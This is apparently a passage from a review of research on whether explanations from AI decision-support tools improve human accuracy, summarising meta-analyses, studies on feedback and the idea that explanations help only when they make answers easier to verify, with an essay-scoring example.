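Three meta-analyses compare people who saw an AI's answer with people who saw the answer and an explanation. Schemmer and colleagues combined nine articles on various comparisons. Haag followed with 14 papers (Haag (2024), in *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*) and then 27 (Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*). All three express effects in standard deviations of people's accuracy:

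| Effect of adding an explanation to the AI's answer | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 analysis | 0.07 | −0.15 to 0.30 |
| 2024 analysis | 0.09 | −0.01 to 0.18 |
| 2026 analysis | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| 2026, low risk of bias only | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| 2026, high risk of bias only | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| 2026, without the high-risk studies | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |

The estimate has hardly changed as evidence has accumulated, but its interval has narrowed. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 is about 0.9 points, or one more correct decision in about 110. In the 2026 analysis, an AI's answer and explanation together had an effect of 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) compared with no help, so most of the benefit comes from the answer.

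Even the small remaining effect may be an overestimate, because it was largest in the studies with the weakest methods. Common problems were unclear procedures for assigning people to groups and the exclusion of participants afterwards. Only four of the 33 studies had a high risk of bias, so the figure of 0.28 is uncertain. Haag also rated studies as low risk if their only shortcoming was the lack of an analysis plan published in advance, so some of these low-risk studies could still have reported their results selectively. A test found no sign of publication bias.

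Feature-attribution explanations did slightly better than average, at 0.11 (0.02 to 0.19). Counterfactual explanations, which show what change to the input would alter the answer, were at −0.02 (−0.26 to 0.21). The intervals overlap so much that the difference may well be due to chance.

The pooled evidence for text is thinner than the totals imply. In the 2022 comparison, the only text task was Carton and colleagues' toxicity experiment, with effects of −0.09, −0.02 and 0.01 for its three kinds of highlight. Schemmer and colleagues found that AI help with explanations had a much larger effect on text than on tabular data (0.72 against 0.01), but they were comparing people who had this help with people who had none, so the result mostly reflects how useful the AI's answers were.

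All three analyses also leave out regression, because they cover only decisions that researchers could mark as right or wrong. Haag suggests studying estimates on a continuous scale in future work. In principle, explanations could help more with such estimates, since a person who finds one fault in a prediction can adjust it a little instead of having to accept or reject it. I don't think we can tell from the pooled figures whether they do.

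In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) compared people working with AI to whichever of the two did better alone. On average the combinations did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations (0.07 to 0.39). They tended to beat the better of the two when that was the person, and to fall short when it was the AI. Explanations made no clear difference to how well the combinations did.

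### Learning from feedback

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis and found that participants learned the correct answer after each decision in only ten. The typical participant made about 30 decisions in a single session, without practice.

They then compared studies with and without this feedback, again measuring performance against the better of the person and the AI:

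| Studies | Estimate | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations, no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The estimated difference is large, at 0.60, but its interval runs from 0 to 0.94. In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations are useful when people can learn from outcomes how reliable the AI is. For example, a teacher who sees the scorer's attributions and then the agreed grade for many essays might notice that its scores are too high when most of the credit goes to the introduction.

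This account is plausible, but no study in the collection randomly assigned who got feedback. The ten studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as easier tasks or a less accurate AI. The negative figure compares people who saw explanations with whichever of the human or the AI did better alone, not with people who saw the AI's answer unexplained, so it doesn't mean that explanations made people worse.

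Feedback is also harder to give for text regression than for quiz questions, because an essay has no known correct grade. A school could have three teachers grade a small set of essays, then let new users of the scorer practise on them and see the teachers' average grade after each one.

### Is the answer cheaper to check?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers the main explanation for all these disappointing results. It argues that an explanation improves decisions only if it helps the person verify that the answer is correct, and that most explanations don't. A person can know how a model arrived at an answer without knowing whether the answer is right.

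Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people also weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit. Their participants solved mazes with the help of an AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the mazes were hard, because following the explained path was much less work than solving the maze. They made little difference when the mazes were easy, since people could check the answer without them. The stakes also matter. In an example from Raees and Papangelis, people have more reason to check an email to their boss than the sentiment of a tweet.

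The account fits several other results. Flat buyers can verify a linear model's arithmetic without learning what a flat is worth, which would explain why seeing the weights didn't help them catch bad prices. Backtranslations and tables of answers let people compare the meaning of a translation with the original, which highlights don't. In a study by Buçinca and colleagues (2020), summarised by Schemmer and colleagues, people judged from photographs whether a meal was high in fat. Those who saw examples of other meals, which are easy to compare with the meal being judged, were better at spotting the AI's errors than those who saw rules, although they preferred and trusted the rules more.

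It fits other results less well. In a study of insulin doses by van der Waa and colleagues, examples made people follow the AI more often whether or not it was right. On the law questions, an expert's explanation should be at least as easy to check as a language model's, but it helped much less. The model's explanations may have spelled out more of the steps. Or they may have been more persuasive when the answer was right and more obviously flawed when it was wrong, which would be specific to that model and those ten questions.

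*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) comes close to a direct test. In the study, 208 people decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Everyone could open the two documents behind the verdict, and two of the three groups also saw a written explanation. People used 73 percent of the correct verdicts and 36 percent of the wrong ones, with no significant difference between the groups. But 83 percent of those without an explanation opened all the documents, compared with 55 and 57 percent in the two groups that saw one.

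The explanations let people check verdicts with less reading, but people did only about as well as before. This is roughly what the account predicts when the evidence is already one click away. Reading less also carries a risk, because people who read a summary instead of the source depend on the summary being accurate. In this study, the researchers had edited the explanations for consistency, and participants had reason to be suspicious because half the verdicts were wrong.

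The account leaves out persuasion and learning, which the experiments suggest are important. The experiment by Matschak and colleagues suggests that an explanation can make an answer easier to check while making people less inclined to check it. If Berger and colleagues are right, people can also benefit from explanations that don't verify any single answer, by learning over many cases when the AI tends to fail.

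For essay scores, the account suggests that word attributions will usually be of little help. They show which words moved the score, but a teacher can verify the score only by reading and grading the essay, which is the work the scorer was supposed to save. Some attributions, though, point to something a teacher can check in seconds. Suppose a scorer gives an essay 3.1, and the largest negative attribution falls on a clumsy, misspelled passage that the student is quoting from a child's letter. The teacher can see that the student shouldn't lose marks for it. If the software then rescores the essay without the passage and returns 3.5, she also has an idea of how much to raise the score.
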